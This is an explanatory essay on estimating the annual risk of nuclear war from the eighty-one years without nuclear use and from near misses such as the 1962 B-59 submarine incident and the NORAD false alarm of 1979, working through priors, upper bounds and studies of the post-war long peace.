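# Estimating the risk of nuclear war from decades without use and from near misses

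## The record since 1945 and what annual risk means

The United States dropped two atomic bombs on Japan in August 1945, and no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since. Researchers use this history to estimate the annual risk of nuclear war in two ways. Some count the years without use and ask how high the risk could have been, given that no weapon was used. Others work out how often crises and false alarms began in those years and judge how likely each is to end in nuclear war. The two methods can give very different estimates, even though both draw on the same eight decades.

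The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima on 6 August 1945 killed about 140,000 people by the end of that year. A second, dropped on Nagasaki three days later, killed about 70,000 more, according to the Associated Press's *Hiroshima observes 81st atomic bomb anniversary, calls for a nuclear-free world* (2026). Nine states now have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) estimates that they held 12,187 warheads in January 2026, including 2,100 to 2,200 on ballistic missiles at high alert. About 9,745 of the warheads were in military stockpiles for potential use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026).

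Recent conflicts have involved nuclear-armed states, but none has used a nuclear weapon. In May 2025 India attacked Pakistani air and missile bases that SIPRI says probably have nuclear roles, and both sides then took steps to avoid escalation. Russia has fired nuclear-capable Oreshnik missiles with conventional warheads at Ukraine, most recently in May 2026. allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026) reports that at the end of November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still calling for a guarantee that nuclear weapons would "never be used again".

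The length of the record without nuclear use depends on the starting date. Counted from August 1945, it is eighty-one years. But in 1945 only one country had the bomb and nobody could retaliate, so those first years are weak evidence of whether the threat of retaliation works. Martin Hellman, in *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, starts the era of nuclear deterrence in 1955, which gives about seventy-one years. In an earlier handout for his students at Stanford University, *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*, he started it around 1960 because he thought there had been too few weapons before then. That gives about sixty-six years.

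### Which event the number is for

People who quote a "risk of nuclear war" often have different events in mind. The broadest definition covers any attack, by anyone and anywhere, in which at least one nuclear weapon explodes. In 2005 the office of the American senator Richard Lugar asked experts for the chance of "an attack involving a nuclear explosion" somewhere in the world within ten years. That wording covers both a terrorist bomb and a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Scouras (2019), in *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, describes a range from a single detonation in a remote area to a large-scale exchange. He argues that analysts concerned with catastrophe should still include the small cases, because a small nuclear war makes a large one more likely.

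A nuclear war between the United States and Russia is a much narrower event. These two states hold about 83 per cent of the stockpiled warheads, so most work on the largest wars concerns them. Even so, such a war could in principle stop after a few detonations. In a full-scale war, each side fires a large part of its arsenal at the other, and people usually picture this when they talk about the end of civilization.

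Unlike these, inadvertent nuclear war is defined by how it begins, and it can be of any size. It is a war begun by a state that wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. In *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War*, a set of Harvard lecture slides, Bunn (2026) distinguishes this from a leader choosing to strike first, a commander firing without authority, and an accidental explosion or launch that sets off a wider exchange. His heading for the false alarm is "Deliberate decision, but mistake". A leader who strikes because he expects an attack soon may also be mistaken, but Bunn classes that as pre-emption, and the definition used here excludes it. An estimate for inadvertent war therefore covers only one of the ways a nuclear war could start.

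The annual risk depends on whether the estimate covers any nuclear use or only full-scale war. Suppose that the chance of any nuclear use were 1 per cent a year, and that one use in five grew into a full-scale war. The chance of a full-scale war would then be 0.2 per cent a year. Two people who quoted these figures without saying which event they meant would seem to disagree, even though the figures are consistent.

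Published work on the risk of nuclear war mixes up different events. Hellman says he will use "nuclear war", "major nuclear war", "full-scale nuclear war" and "failure of nuclear deterrence" interchangeably, though he grants that a nuclear war could stay limited. His Stanford handout is more careful and treats the first use of a nuclear weapon and escalation to full-scale war as separate steps, each with its own probability. It is also unclear which event the most famous estimate covers. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy put the odds of war between one in three and even. Bunn lists this as a guess about nuclear war, while Scouras describes it as the chance that the Soviets would go to war. Hellman concedes in a footnote to the handout that remarks like Kennedy's could refer to a conventional war or to a full-scale nuclear one.

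### Why the number needs a period

Kennedy's figure was also the risk from a single crisis, not an annual risk. Hellman refuses to use the phrase "the probability of a nuclear war" because it has no meaning without a length of time. The chance of a war within the next week is tiny, but the chance of one before the year 3000 may be large.

Risk estimates that cover different periods are easy to compare wrongly. Scouras collects several estimates of nuclear terrorism, including the physicist Richard Garwin's 20 per cent chance per year of an attack on an American or European city and the political scientist Graham Allison's 50 per cent chance within a decade. Garwin's estimate is the higher of the two, although the figure is smaller, because 20 per cent per year comes to about 90 per cent over ten years.

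The conversion takes one line. Let p be the annual probability. The chance of getting through one year without the event is 1 − p. If every year carries the same risk, independently of the others, the chance of getting through n years is 1 − p multiplied by itself n times, and the chance that the event happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Under the constant-rate model, a risk of 1 per cent a year gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, over a century. Adding up the yearly risks would give 100 per cent, which is too high because each year's risk applies only if all the earlier years passed safely. The difference hardly matters for small risks. At 0.1 per cent a year, the risk over a century is 9.5 per cent, which Stanford University's handout rounds to 10.

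| Annual probability | Over 10 years | Over 85 years | Over 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.33% | 3% | 25% | 28% |
| 1% | 10% | 57% | 63% |
| 3% | 26% | 92% | 95% |

The 85-year column uses Hellman's figure for the life expectancy of a child born today. At an annual risk of 1 per cent, a nuclear war is more likely than not within that child's lifetime. At a third of a per cent, the chance is one in four. Hellman's handout also compares the risk of nuclear war with that of modern nuclear power plants, which engineers design to have at most a one in a million chance of catastrophic failure per year. A 1 per cent annual risk of nuclear war is like having ten thousand such plants around one's home town.

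Nobody believes that the risk has been the same every year. Hellman thinks the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis probably held more than a tenth of all the risk in the sixty-six years he was considering. He uses a constant rate anyway, because no one can predict when the next such month will come. An annual figure still works reasonably well as an average over calm and dangerous years. If nine years of a decade each carry a risk of 0.1 per cent and the other carries a risk of 10 per cent, the chance of at least one war in that decade is 10.8 per cent. Spreading the same total risk evenly over the ten years gives 10.4 per cent.

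The table's figures for long periods are better read as a way to understand what an annual rate means than as forecasts. The figures for a century hold only if the average annual risk stays the same throughout, despite changes of government, weapons and alliances that nobody can foresee. Hellman says he is trying to estimate the rate for the next few decades at most.

### Near misses and accident chains

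Counting years considers only whether a war happened in each one. To get more out of the record, analysts borrow from engineering, and Hellman explains the idea with the Concorde, a supersonic airliner. No Concorde had crashed before July 2000. Then a tyre hit debris on a runway in France and burst, rupturing a fuel tank. The leaking fuel caught fire, and the fire brought the aircraft down.

Those four steps make up an accident chain, the sequence from an initiating event (here the burst tyre) to the catastrophe. Hellman cites the French accident investigators, who counted fifty-seven earlier Concorde tyre failures, six of which pierced a tank. They put the average at one tyre failure per 1,500 flights, against about one per 100,000 for a long-haul aircraft such as the Airbus A340. A flight on which a tyre burst and pierced a tank, but which landed safely, was a near miss because it went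 part of the way to catastrophe. The escalation probability is the chance that a near miss of a given kind, once begun, ends in catastrophe. For the Concorde it would be the chance that a pierced tank leads to a crash.

The Concorde fleet's clean record had been weaker evidence of safety than it looked, because the planes flew so little. According to a newspaper report that Hellman quotes, the Boeing 737 fleet flew more hours in a week than the Concordes flew in their whole existence. A single crash moved the Concorde from the safest airliner to the most dangerous by the usual statistic, losses per million flights. Hellman thinks people should have taken the tyre record as a warning earlier.

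Hellman's Concorde example benefits from hindsight. Six pierced tanks in fifty-seven tire failures give a fair estimate of one step in the accident, but there were no Concorde data for the last two steps, from leak to fire and from fire to crash. Hellman suggests that engineers could have used data on fuel fires in other aircraft. The gap in the data is wider for nuclear war. He proposes studying failures of deterrence before the nuclear age, such as the start of the First World War, and war games that ended in nuclear exchanges, but it is hard to say how closely either resembles a real path to nuclear war. He also grants that crises vary in severity and are driven by people's decisions, whereas a pump in a power plant either works or has failed.

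The general method still applies. An analyst lists the ways in which a nuclear war could begin, estimates how often each initiating event occurs, and multiplies that by the escalation probability, the chance that the event leads to nuclear war. Suppose that one kind of dangerous event begins once in twenty years, which is 5 per cent a year. If its escalation probability is one in fifty, it adds 0.1 per cent to the annual risk, or about 10 per cent over a century. If the escalation probability is one in five, it adds 1 per cent a year, or about 63 per cent over a century. Analysts can use history to estimate, at least roughly, how often such events begin, but they have no example of one escalating to nuclear war. The Cuban crisis stopped short of it, as did the false alarm of 1983, when the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a warning of American missiles was wrong.

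### What depends on the answer

Hellman presents the subject as a way to settle a disagreement between two former American secretaries of defence. James Schlesinger, who served under Presidents Nixon and Ford, gave his view in a 2009 interview, excerpted in RealClearWorld's *Why We Don't Want a Nuclear-Free World* (2009). He said the United States would need a strong deterrent for decades and, in his judgment, "more or less in perpetuity". He argued that the weapons are used every day to deter enemies and reassure allies. He thought the hope of abolishing them was utopian, and compared it to the Kellogg-Briand Pact of the 1920s, in which states renounced war.

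Robert McNamara held the same office for seven years, including during the Cuban crisis, and came to the opposite view. In *The Fog of War*, Morris's documentary about him, he says that the indefinite combination of human fallibility and nuclear weapons "will destroy nations". He says that Kennedy, Khrushchev and Castro were all rational and that luck prevented war. He adds that commanders normally learn from their mistakes, but that there will be no such learning period with nuclear weapons. Morris chose the lessons that structure the film, but McNamara had put nearly the same sentence about fallibility and nuclear weapons in his own list of lessons, which he wrote in March 2003 and which the Choices Program, a publisher of classroom materials, prints.

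Scouras points out that even a very low annual likelihood of nuclear war leads to near certainty over enough years if it does not fall, so any constant risk would eventually prove McNamara right. The disagreement must therefore be about how large the annual risk is. At one in a hundred million per year, which Hellman offers as an acceptable level, a thousand years of deterrence would carry a risk of about one in a hundred thousand. At 1 per cent per year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for the same thousand years would be less than one in twenty thousand. An estimate that was wrong by a factor of ten could still distinguish these two cases, which is why Hellman thinks crude estimates are worth having.

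He is right about that, but an estimate of the risk would not settle the whole disagreement between the two men. Schlesinger thought that giving up the deterrent was also dangerous. Scouras notes that some scholars credit nuclear weapons with preventing large conventional wars, and warns that smaller arsenals might make a nuclear war less terrible but more likely. Someone who accepted an annual risk of 1 per cent could still believe that the alternatives were worse, but would find it much harder to defend nuclear deterrence as a permanent arrangement.

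Both men were looking at the same history. Hellman compares each year to a coin toss that has so far always come up tails, meaning no war. A long run of tails is some evidence that the coin favours tails. But in a few years, above all 1962, the coin seemed to stand on its edge before it fell. An estimate of the annual risk therefore depends on how much weight to give the years without war and how much to give the near misses.

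## What eighty-one years without nuclear use can show

Many people infer from the long absence of nuclear war that the annual risk must be low. In 2008, Hellman wrote that people who reason this way would reject any change to nuclear policy as too risky, because they saw sixty-three years without a world war as "a record run" and thought it best not to "mess with success".

The argument has three premises. The first is that no state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. The second is that some state would probably have used one by now if the annual risk were high. The third is that whatever determines the risk will stay much the same. Anyone who accepts all three should conclude that the annual risk is low.

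The political scientist John Mueller makes this argument in *Nuclear Weapons Don't Matter* (2018). He lists disasters that experts have feared since the 1940s, including surprise attacks, accidental wars and nuclear terrorism, and points out that none has happened. "Either we are the luckiest people in history or the risks have been overstated," he writes. In *Atomic Obsession* (2009), he also argues that nuclear weapons have had little effect on history and are unlikely to shape much of the future.

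Mueller also collects forecasts of doom, some of which support his case better than others. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow wrongly called it a "certainty" that several nuclear weapons would go off within ten years. Even if he meant only a 90 per cent chance, that implies about 21 per cent a year, which would make the chance of getting from 1960 to 2026 without such an event about one in four million. But Mueller quotes Hans Morgenthau too, a leading theorist of international relations, who said in 1979 that the world was moving "ineluctably" towards a strategic nuclear war. The years since then can't refute him, because the remark, as Mueller quotes it, gives no date for the war, and an annual risk of 1 per cent would also lead to one eventually.

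Mueller also offers an explanation for the clean record. He thinks the Second World War had already taught the great powers to avoid another, and that Soviet leaders never seriously considered attacking the United States or Western Europe. He cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who came to that view after studying the documents, and the American diplomat George Kennan, who shared it. If they are right, there is some reason to expect the peace to last, but this explanation covers only wars that somebody wants. A leader who wants peace may still start a war after wrongly concluding that missiles are on their way. Mueller credits better safety practices, but his case against accidental war in this article is mostly that no such war has happened.

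Nina Tannenwald replied to Mueller's article in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*. According to Gideon Rose's introduction to the issue, she argued that there had been enough near misses to demonstrate the danger, and asked why anyone would go on playing Russian roulette.

### How probable a clean record is

Nobody disputes that the record is clean, although a full-scale war might have left few people to examine it, which is a problem of observation selection. The claim that a high-risk world would have had a nuclear war by now is harder to judge, because it depends on what counts as high. Under the constant-rate model, the chance of n clean years in a row at an annual probability of p is

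(1 − p)ⁿ.

Statisticians call this the likelihood of p, given the record. For the eighty-one years since August 1945 it takes these values:

| Annual probability | Chance of 81 clean years |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.02% (about 1 in 5,000) |
| 3% | 8% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.01% | 99% |

An annual risk of 10 per cent is almost impossible to reconcile with the record. Hellman (2020), in *Comments on NRC Study Mandated by Section 1674 of the FY2020 NDAA*, does the same calculation for sixty years of mutual deterrence and finds that, at that risk, the chance of avoiding nuclear war would be less than one in 500. He adds in a footnote that 10 per cent might need to be reconsidered if McNamara was right about luck. That is true in principle, since unlikely things do happen. But eighty-one years without nuclear use is more than 2,000 times as probable at an annual risk of 1 per cent as at 10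 per cent, so the near misses would have to be very strong evidence for the higher figure to outweigh the record.

The record is much less useful for distinguishing an annual risk of 1 per cent from one of 0.1 per cent. Eighty-one years without nuclear use would be 44 per cent likely at the higher rate and 92 per cent likely at the lower one, so the record favours the lower rate by only about 2 to 1. Even a rate of zero, which would make a clean record certain, is favoured over 1 per cent by only 2.3 to 1.

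Mueller's choice between extraordinary luck and overstated risk therefore leaves out the most important case, in which the risk is serious but surviving this long takes only ordinary luck. A risk of 1 per cent a year is dangerously high over a lifetime, yet a world with that risk would get through eighty-one years almost half the time.

How much the record should change someone's estimate also depends on what they believed before. Suppose someone thought an annual risk of 1 per cent was nine times as likely as one of 0.1 per cent, perhaps after reading about the Cuban crisis. After taking account of eighty-one years without nuclear use, they should still think it more than four times as likely. The record itself would favour 0.1 per cent over 1 per cent by 20 to 1 only after about 330 years without use, in the 2270s.

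The same formula can test a model built from the causes of nuclear war. If the model implies a high annual risk, its author has to explain why no war has happened. Barrett, Baum and Hostetler checked their model of nuclear war started by a false alarm against the historical record.

### Getting an estimate from zero events

The simplest estimate of an annual probability is the number of events divided by the number of years. For eighty-one years without nuclear use, that gives zero, which is implausibly low. Statisticians have several better methods, but these produce quite different estimates.

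One way to use the record is to find the highest annual risk that it leaves reasonably plausible. By convention, this is the probability p at which 81 years without nuclear use would have only a 5 per cent chance. Solving (1 − p)⁸¹ = 0.05 gives p = 3.6 per cent. Dividing three by the number of years gives a close approximation, 3.7 per cent. Statisticians call the 3.6 per cent figure a 95 per cent upper bound, so it is a mistake to quote it as an estimate of the risk of nuclear war.

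Laplace's rule of succession gives a single estimate of p. It assumes that, before any evidence, every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Multiplying this prior by the likelihood (1 − p)⁸¹ gives the posterior, whose average is 1/(81 + 2), or about 1.2 per cent.

The Jeffreys estimate, named after the statistician Harold Jeffreys, starts from a prior with more weight near 0 and 1. It gives 0.5/(81 + 1), or about 0.6 per cent.

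Both estimates come from the same formula. If the prior is a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for an unknown probability, it has two settings, a and b. They work like imaginary data: a years with a nuclear war and b years without one. After n real years without a war, the estimate is

a / (a + b + n).

Laplace's rule adds two imaginary years to the record, one with nuclear use and one without, and gives an annual risk of 1.2 per cent. Jeffreys's rule adds half a year of each kind and gives 0.6 per cent. The real record adds eighty-one years to the denominator but nothing to the numerator, because none of those years included nuclear use. The twofold gap between the estimates therefore comes entirely from how much imaginary data the analyst chose to add before looking at the record.

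Saying that there is a 95 per cent chance that the risk is below a given figure requires a prior. The upper bound of 3.6 per cent doesn't use one, so it doesn't support such a statement, although people often read it that way. With Laplace's prior, the figure is also 3.6 per cent, and with Jeffreys's it is about 2.3 per cent.

Laplace's prior implies an implausibly high 50 per cent chance of nuclear war in the first year, or on the first day if one counts in days. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, proposes changing the rule to 1/(N + M + 2), where N is the number of years without a nuclear war and the analyst picks M to give a reasonable risk for the first year. The essay takes nuclear war after 1949 as an example, with M = 50, for a starting risk of about 2 per cent. After the seventy-seven years without nuclear war since then, the formula gives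 about 0.8 per cent. This is more sensible, but the analyst still has to justify setting M at 50.

Another sign that these estimates depend heavily on the prior is that the rule of succession gives 1.2 per cent a year for both nuclear use and full-scale nuclear war, since the record contains neither. A full-scale war has to begin with a first use, so both figures can be right only if every use grows into a full-scale war. The upper bound doesn't have this problem, because a ceiling of 3.6 per cent on any use is also a ceiling on full-scale war, although the true figure for full-scale war may be far lower.

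The uncertainty about p also matters for long forecasts. If the annual risk were known to be 1.2 per cent, the chance of nuclear use over the next century would be 70 per cent. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, instead treats the annual risk as unknown and gives it a beta distribution. With Laplace's prior and eighty-one years without nuclear use, the chance over the century is 55 per cent. The figure is lower because p may be tiny, in which case a hundred years would probably pass without a war, and because a very high p can't produce more than one first war. Compounding a single annual estimate over a century therefore tends to overstate the risk.

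### When to start counting

So far the count has run from August 1945. Starting from either of Hellman's dates, 1955 or 1960, leaves fewer clean years and raises every estimate a little:

| Count starts | Clean years | 95% upper bound | Rule of succession | Jeffreys estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 81 | 3.6% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 1955 | 71 | 4.1% | 1.4% | 0.7% |
| 1960 | 66 | 4.4% | 1.5% | 0.7% |

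The choice between these years affects the estimate less than the choice between Laplace's uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, and only a much shorter record would change that.

The count from 1945 also begins just after the bombs fell on Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Including 1945 would give one year with nuclear use in eighty-two. Laplace's general rule adds one to the number of events and two to the number of years, which gives 2/84, or 2.4 per cent, twice the earlier estimate. There is good reason to leave 1945 out when estimating the risk of war between nuclear-armed states, since Japan was not one, but leaving it out is harder to justify when estimating the risk of any nuclear use.

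For some pairs of states, the relevant record is short. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons openly in 1998, so for about twenty-eight years either could have answered a nuclear attack with one of its own. Twenty-eight years without nuclear use give an upper bound of about 10 per cent a year. A risk that high is absurd for the world as a whole, given the record since 1945, but the shorter record barely excludes it for these two countries, which have fought each other during that time.

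### Risk that rises and falls

The calculations above assume the same risk every year. But Hellman assigns over a tenth of the era's risk to the worst month of the Cuban missile crisis, which made up 0.13 per cent of the time. On his figures, that month was nearly eighty times as dangerous as an average one. If the risk over the whole era averaged 1 per cent a year, that month alone would have carried a risk of roughly 7 per cent.

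Variation in risk from year to year weakens the upper bound less than one might expect. The chance of a clean record is the product of the chances of getting through each year. For a given average risk, that product is largest when every year is equally dangerous. If the average were above 3.6 per cent, the chance of a clean record would therefore be less than 5 per cent, however unevenly the risk was spread. The bound holds for the average over the past eighty-one years, but it cannot be applied to a single year such as 1962.

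In his 2020 comments, Hellman also sees smaller rises in risk during the wars in Georgia and Ukraine. But he says a constant rate is perhaps the only possible model for the future, since nobody can predict such periods.

That is a good reason for not trying to name the dangerous years, but not for assuming that they will be as frequent or as dangerous as before. Leaders may have learned from 1962, which would lower the average risk. The number of nuclear-armed states has grown from one in 1945 to nine now, which could raise it. Projecting a constant rate from the past assumes that such changes roughly cancel out, and we can't tell from the clean record whether they do.

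### Whether the long peace is unusual

Nobody can check directly whether the rate of nuclear war has changed, because there have been no nuclear wars since 1945. Wars between states are common enough to test for such a change. If they became rarer or smaller after the Second World War, this would support Mueller's view that the great powers learned to avoid them. Historians often call the decades since 1945 the "long peace", and statisticians disagree about whether it was more than good luck.

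The usual starting point is Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist who studied the wars of 1820 to 1945. He claimed that new wars begin at random at a constant rate, as in the constant-rate model, and that their sizes follow a power law, which means that most are small but a few enormous ones account for much of the killing. Clauset tests whether these claims still hold for modern data in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), which follows his earlier analysis in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018).

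Clauset, a computer scientist, tested Richardson's model on a standard list of ninety-five wars between states from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. A new war began every 1.91 years on average. The model passed the tests for both the size and the timing of wars. The timing test gave a p-value of 0.13. In this kind of work, a value below 0.1 is commonly counted against a model, so the constant rate passed fairly narrowly.

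Clauset then looked at "large" wars, the top quarter by battle deaths, each with at least 26,625. There were ten between 1914 and 1939, or one every 2.7 years, but only five from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To test whether chance could explain this drop, he simulated many alternative histories. He kept the start dates of the ninety-five wars but gave each war a size drawn at random from the whole list, so a war in 1990 was as likely to be large as one in 1850, and there was no underlying trend.

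About 62 per cent of the simulated histories contained a stretch of sixty-four years or more with five or fewer large wars. Long quiet periods are normal when a few wars are enormous and many are smaller. Even a burst like that of 1914 to 1939, with ten or more large wars in twenty-seven years, occurred in about 11 per cent of the simulations.

The 62 per cent is the chance that such a peace appears somewhere in the 181 years, which is higher than the chance that it appears in a particular period. The list contains twenty-four large wars. At that average rate, a sixty-four-year period chosen in advance would have about 8.5 of them, and would have five or fewer about 15 per cent of the time. Even that is not unusual enough to show that anything changed. The 15 per cent also assumes that the period was chosen in advance, but people began talking about a long peace because they had noticed one.

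Clauset extended his simulations and found that the post-war rate of large wars would have to continue for about another hundred years before the peace counted as evidence. With no large wars at all after 2003, it would take only a few decades less. In *Here's why our postwar long peace is fragile*, published in Nautilus, he gives a range of 100 to 140 years and says that a richer model, with information on who fought whom and why, might shorten it.

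Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, used the same data and also found that the lull since 1945 was within the normal range of variation, according to the university's Mershon Center. He did find that states started fewer conflicts after the Cold War. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?* he says that another 70 to 75 years would have to pass without a war on the scale of the two world wars before anyone could be confident that the underlying rate of such wars had changed.

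Other statisticians do find a change. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, ordered the wars by starting date and used an algorithm to find points where the distribution of deaths shifted. The algorithm adds a break only if the improvement in fit outweighs a penalty for the extra complexity. They found breaks around 1910 and 1950, on either side of the world wars, and others around the 1830s and 1994. They had first tested many alternative methods on artificial data with one known break, and most failed to find exactly one, so the choice of method can easily decide the result.

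Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, also conclude that 1950 is the most likely point of change. They model wars of all sizes, whereas some earlier work looked only at the largest. The date is uncertain, though. Hjort saw a clear difference between the periods before and after, but he told Apollon, the University of Oslo's research magazine, that the break might have come in 1945 or at the end of the Vietnam War.

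Some of the dispute is about how to measure the size of a war. Spagat and van Weezel (2018), in *On the decline of war*, use battle deaths per 100,000 people in the world, and with this measure they could reject the hypothesis of no change for some definitions of a large war. It is the right measure for estimating how likely a random person is to die in battle. Clauset objects that the world's population has grown so much that dividing by it nearly always makes war seem to decline, even if wars are as frequent and as deadly as ever. His objection is persuasive for the risk of nuclear war, because that risk depends on how often wars start and how far they escalate, and population growth does not by itself reduce either.

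Ninety-five wars is a small sample, and Clauset claims only that any change cannot have been dramatic. He also suggests that wars among European powers may have become less common while wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia became more common, so that the world total stayed level. That possibility matters because Mueller's explanation is mainly about the great powers, which could have become more peaceful without the worldwide figures showing it.

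Taken at face value, Clauset's model gives a 43 per cent chance per century of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War, or roughly 0.6 per cent a year. This is not an estimate for nuclear war, which the model does not represent and which could begin in a small conflict. But it implies that eight decades without another world war are at most weak evidence that such wars no longer happen.

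A constant rate for the whole world can also hide large differences between pairs of states. Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval*, measured 2,369 gaps between successive armed conflicts involving the same two states, from 1816 to 2014. They counted threats and displays of force as well as wars. If each pair had the same constant rate, the gaps would follow an exponential curve. A power law fitted much better for gaps between about 250 days and 55 years. Many conflicts came soon after the previous one, while some pairs went decades without another.

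This finding may mean that the danger between two states falls the longer they avoid a clash and jumps when they have one. But pooling the gaps between clashes from pairs of states with different but constant clash rates could produce a similar pattern, so the finding alone can't show which explanation is right. If the danger does fall with time, a long calm between Washington and Moscow is more reassuring than the constant-rate model implies, but a new confrontation between them would undo much of that reassurance.

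## The near misses and how close they came

The decades without nuclear use favour an annual risk of 0.1 per cent over one of 1 per cent by only about two to one. A more precise estimate requires looking at what happened during those years, especially the crises and false alarms that people remember as nearly ending in nuclear war. To use such an event in an estimate, an analyst has to know how far it went, what else would have had to happen before a war began, and whether the account is true. Several of the most famous accounts have changed considerably since they first appeared, as witnesses came forward and governments released documents.

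### Cuba, October 1962

On 1 October 1962 four Soviet diesel submarines left Kola Bay in the Arctic for Cuba. Each carried one torpedo with a nuclear warhead. *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Burr and Blanton, 2002) points out that the US Navy did not know about these warheads. Later that month President Kennedy learned of the Soviet missiles in Cuba and ordered a naval blockade. On 27 October American ships tracked down one of the submarines, B-59, and dropped small practice depth charges to make it surface. The crew had been out of touch with Moscow for two days and did not know whether war had begun, according to *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett, 2018).

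The story of the nuclear torpedo on B-59 came from Vadim Orlov, who ran the submarine's radio intercept unit. In his recollection, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), the captain, Valentin Savitsky, loses his temper while B-59 is still under water and shouts, "We will die, but we will sink them all". Savitsky then calms down, consults the political officer and Vasily Arkhipov, the chief of staff of the submarine brigade, and decides to surface. In the usual story, Savitsky wanted to fire the torpedo and Arkhipov refused to allow it, but Orlov does not describe a veto in this recollection. Baum and colleagues trace that detail to a 2002 newspaper report.

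Later accounts place the scene on the surface. The National Security Archive (2022), a research institute in Washington that publishes declassified documents, summarises a version from Ryurik Ketov, who commanded one of the other submarines. In his account, B-59 had already surfaced that night to charge its batteries when American planes flew low over it with searchlights on and fired their guns close by. Savitsky, dazzled on the conning tower, thought that war had started, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. He could not get below quickly because a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling and called Savitsky back, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

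Two more officers from B-59 have since confirmed Orlov's account that Savitsky called for the torpedo, but none of the three witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only public talk about it, in 1997, he avoided the question, saying only that a commander in that position could have dived by instinct and taken the planes for attackers. Baum and colleagues also cite an interview in which the submarine's communications officer said that the crew never came close to firing the torpedo on purpose, though he thought an accident was possible.

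Savitsky probably gave some kind of order about the torpedo, but it is much less clear that anybody would have carried it out. Sources disagree about whether the crew had the authority to fire without permission from Moscow. For a nuclear war to follow, the crew would have had to obey the order, the torpedo would have had to hit an American ship, and Kennedy would have had to respond with nuclear weapons.

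Two American U-2 aircraft added to the danger on the same day. Major Charles Maultsby took off in one from Alaska to collect air samples near the North Pole, lost his way when the northern lights hid the stars he was steering by, and flew into Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters took off to intercept him, and American fighters took off to escort him home. The American fighters carried nuclear-armed air-to-air missiles because the Air Force was on a raised alert. The two groups never met. War would have required them to clash or the Soviets to conclude that Maultsby was scouting for an attack. Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy the next day that his forces could easily have mistaken the plane for a nuclear bomber. The flight is well documented, but there is little evidence of what Soviet commanders thought during it.

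A Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Soviet officers on the island had fired it without asking Moscow. Kennedy's advisers had agreed days earlier that the United States would bomb the missile site responsible if this happened, but Kennedy decided to wait. The evidence is unusually good because he was secretly recording the meetings. From that point, nuclear war would have required an American air strike, a Soviet reply and probably an invasion of Cuba.

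The invading troops would have met nuclear weapons that Washington knew nothing about. In Morris's documentary, McNamara says he learned only in 1992, at a meeting in Havana, that 162 nuclear warheads had been on the island, including 90 for battlefield use. Castro told him there that he had recommended using nuclear weapons. Moscow had ordered its commander in Cuba not to use them without its approval, but nobody can know whether he would have obeyed with American troops ashore. The weapons raised the escalation probability of other events that month, such as the loss of Anderson's plane, but they were not a near miss in themselves because nothing happened to them. The Americans judging the danger at the time could not allow for them.

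### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 did not arise from any real confrontation. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), run jointly by the United States and Canada, watched for missile attacks and passed warnings to other command posts. If a warning came in, duty officers first held a missile display conference. If they could not dismiss it, they held a threat assessment conference with more senior officers. The president, who alone could order a launch, joined only the third call, the missile attack conference.

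On 9 November 1979, US warning screens showed a large Soviet attack. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reprints the best-known account, from the memoirs of the former CIA director Robert Gates. Colonel William Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to tell him that the Soviet Union had launched about 250 missiles. In a second call, Odom raised the number to 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute away from telephoning Carter when Odom called again to say that other warning systems had detected nothing.

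Ten fighters had taken off by then, and so had the president's emergency command plane, without the president. *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball 2019) calls this one of the most dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age. But Carter would have had to believe the warning and order a launch within a few minutes, while the radars and satellites showed nothing. Those satellites could detect Soviet launches almost anywhere on Earth, according to PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*. NORAD officers later told Senator Gary Hart that they had thought the warning very probably false almost from the start. Brzezinski would have passed the warning to the president, but he knew less than those officers did, so his last minute is a poor measure of how close the war was.

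Documents confirm the alarm and the alert that followed, but some details are doubtful. Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, and neither of his figures matches the 1,400 missiles given in a later National Security Archive posting. Baum and colleagues list the usual explanation, that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the Archive says this is wrong. Software that simulated an attack was running as a test, and it somehow got into the live warning display. NORAD's commander admitted that his staff could not reproduce the failure. The cause matters for a risk estimate because better training might prevent a careless mistake, but a fault that nobody understands may happen again. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for such tests but had not received the money.

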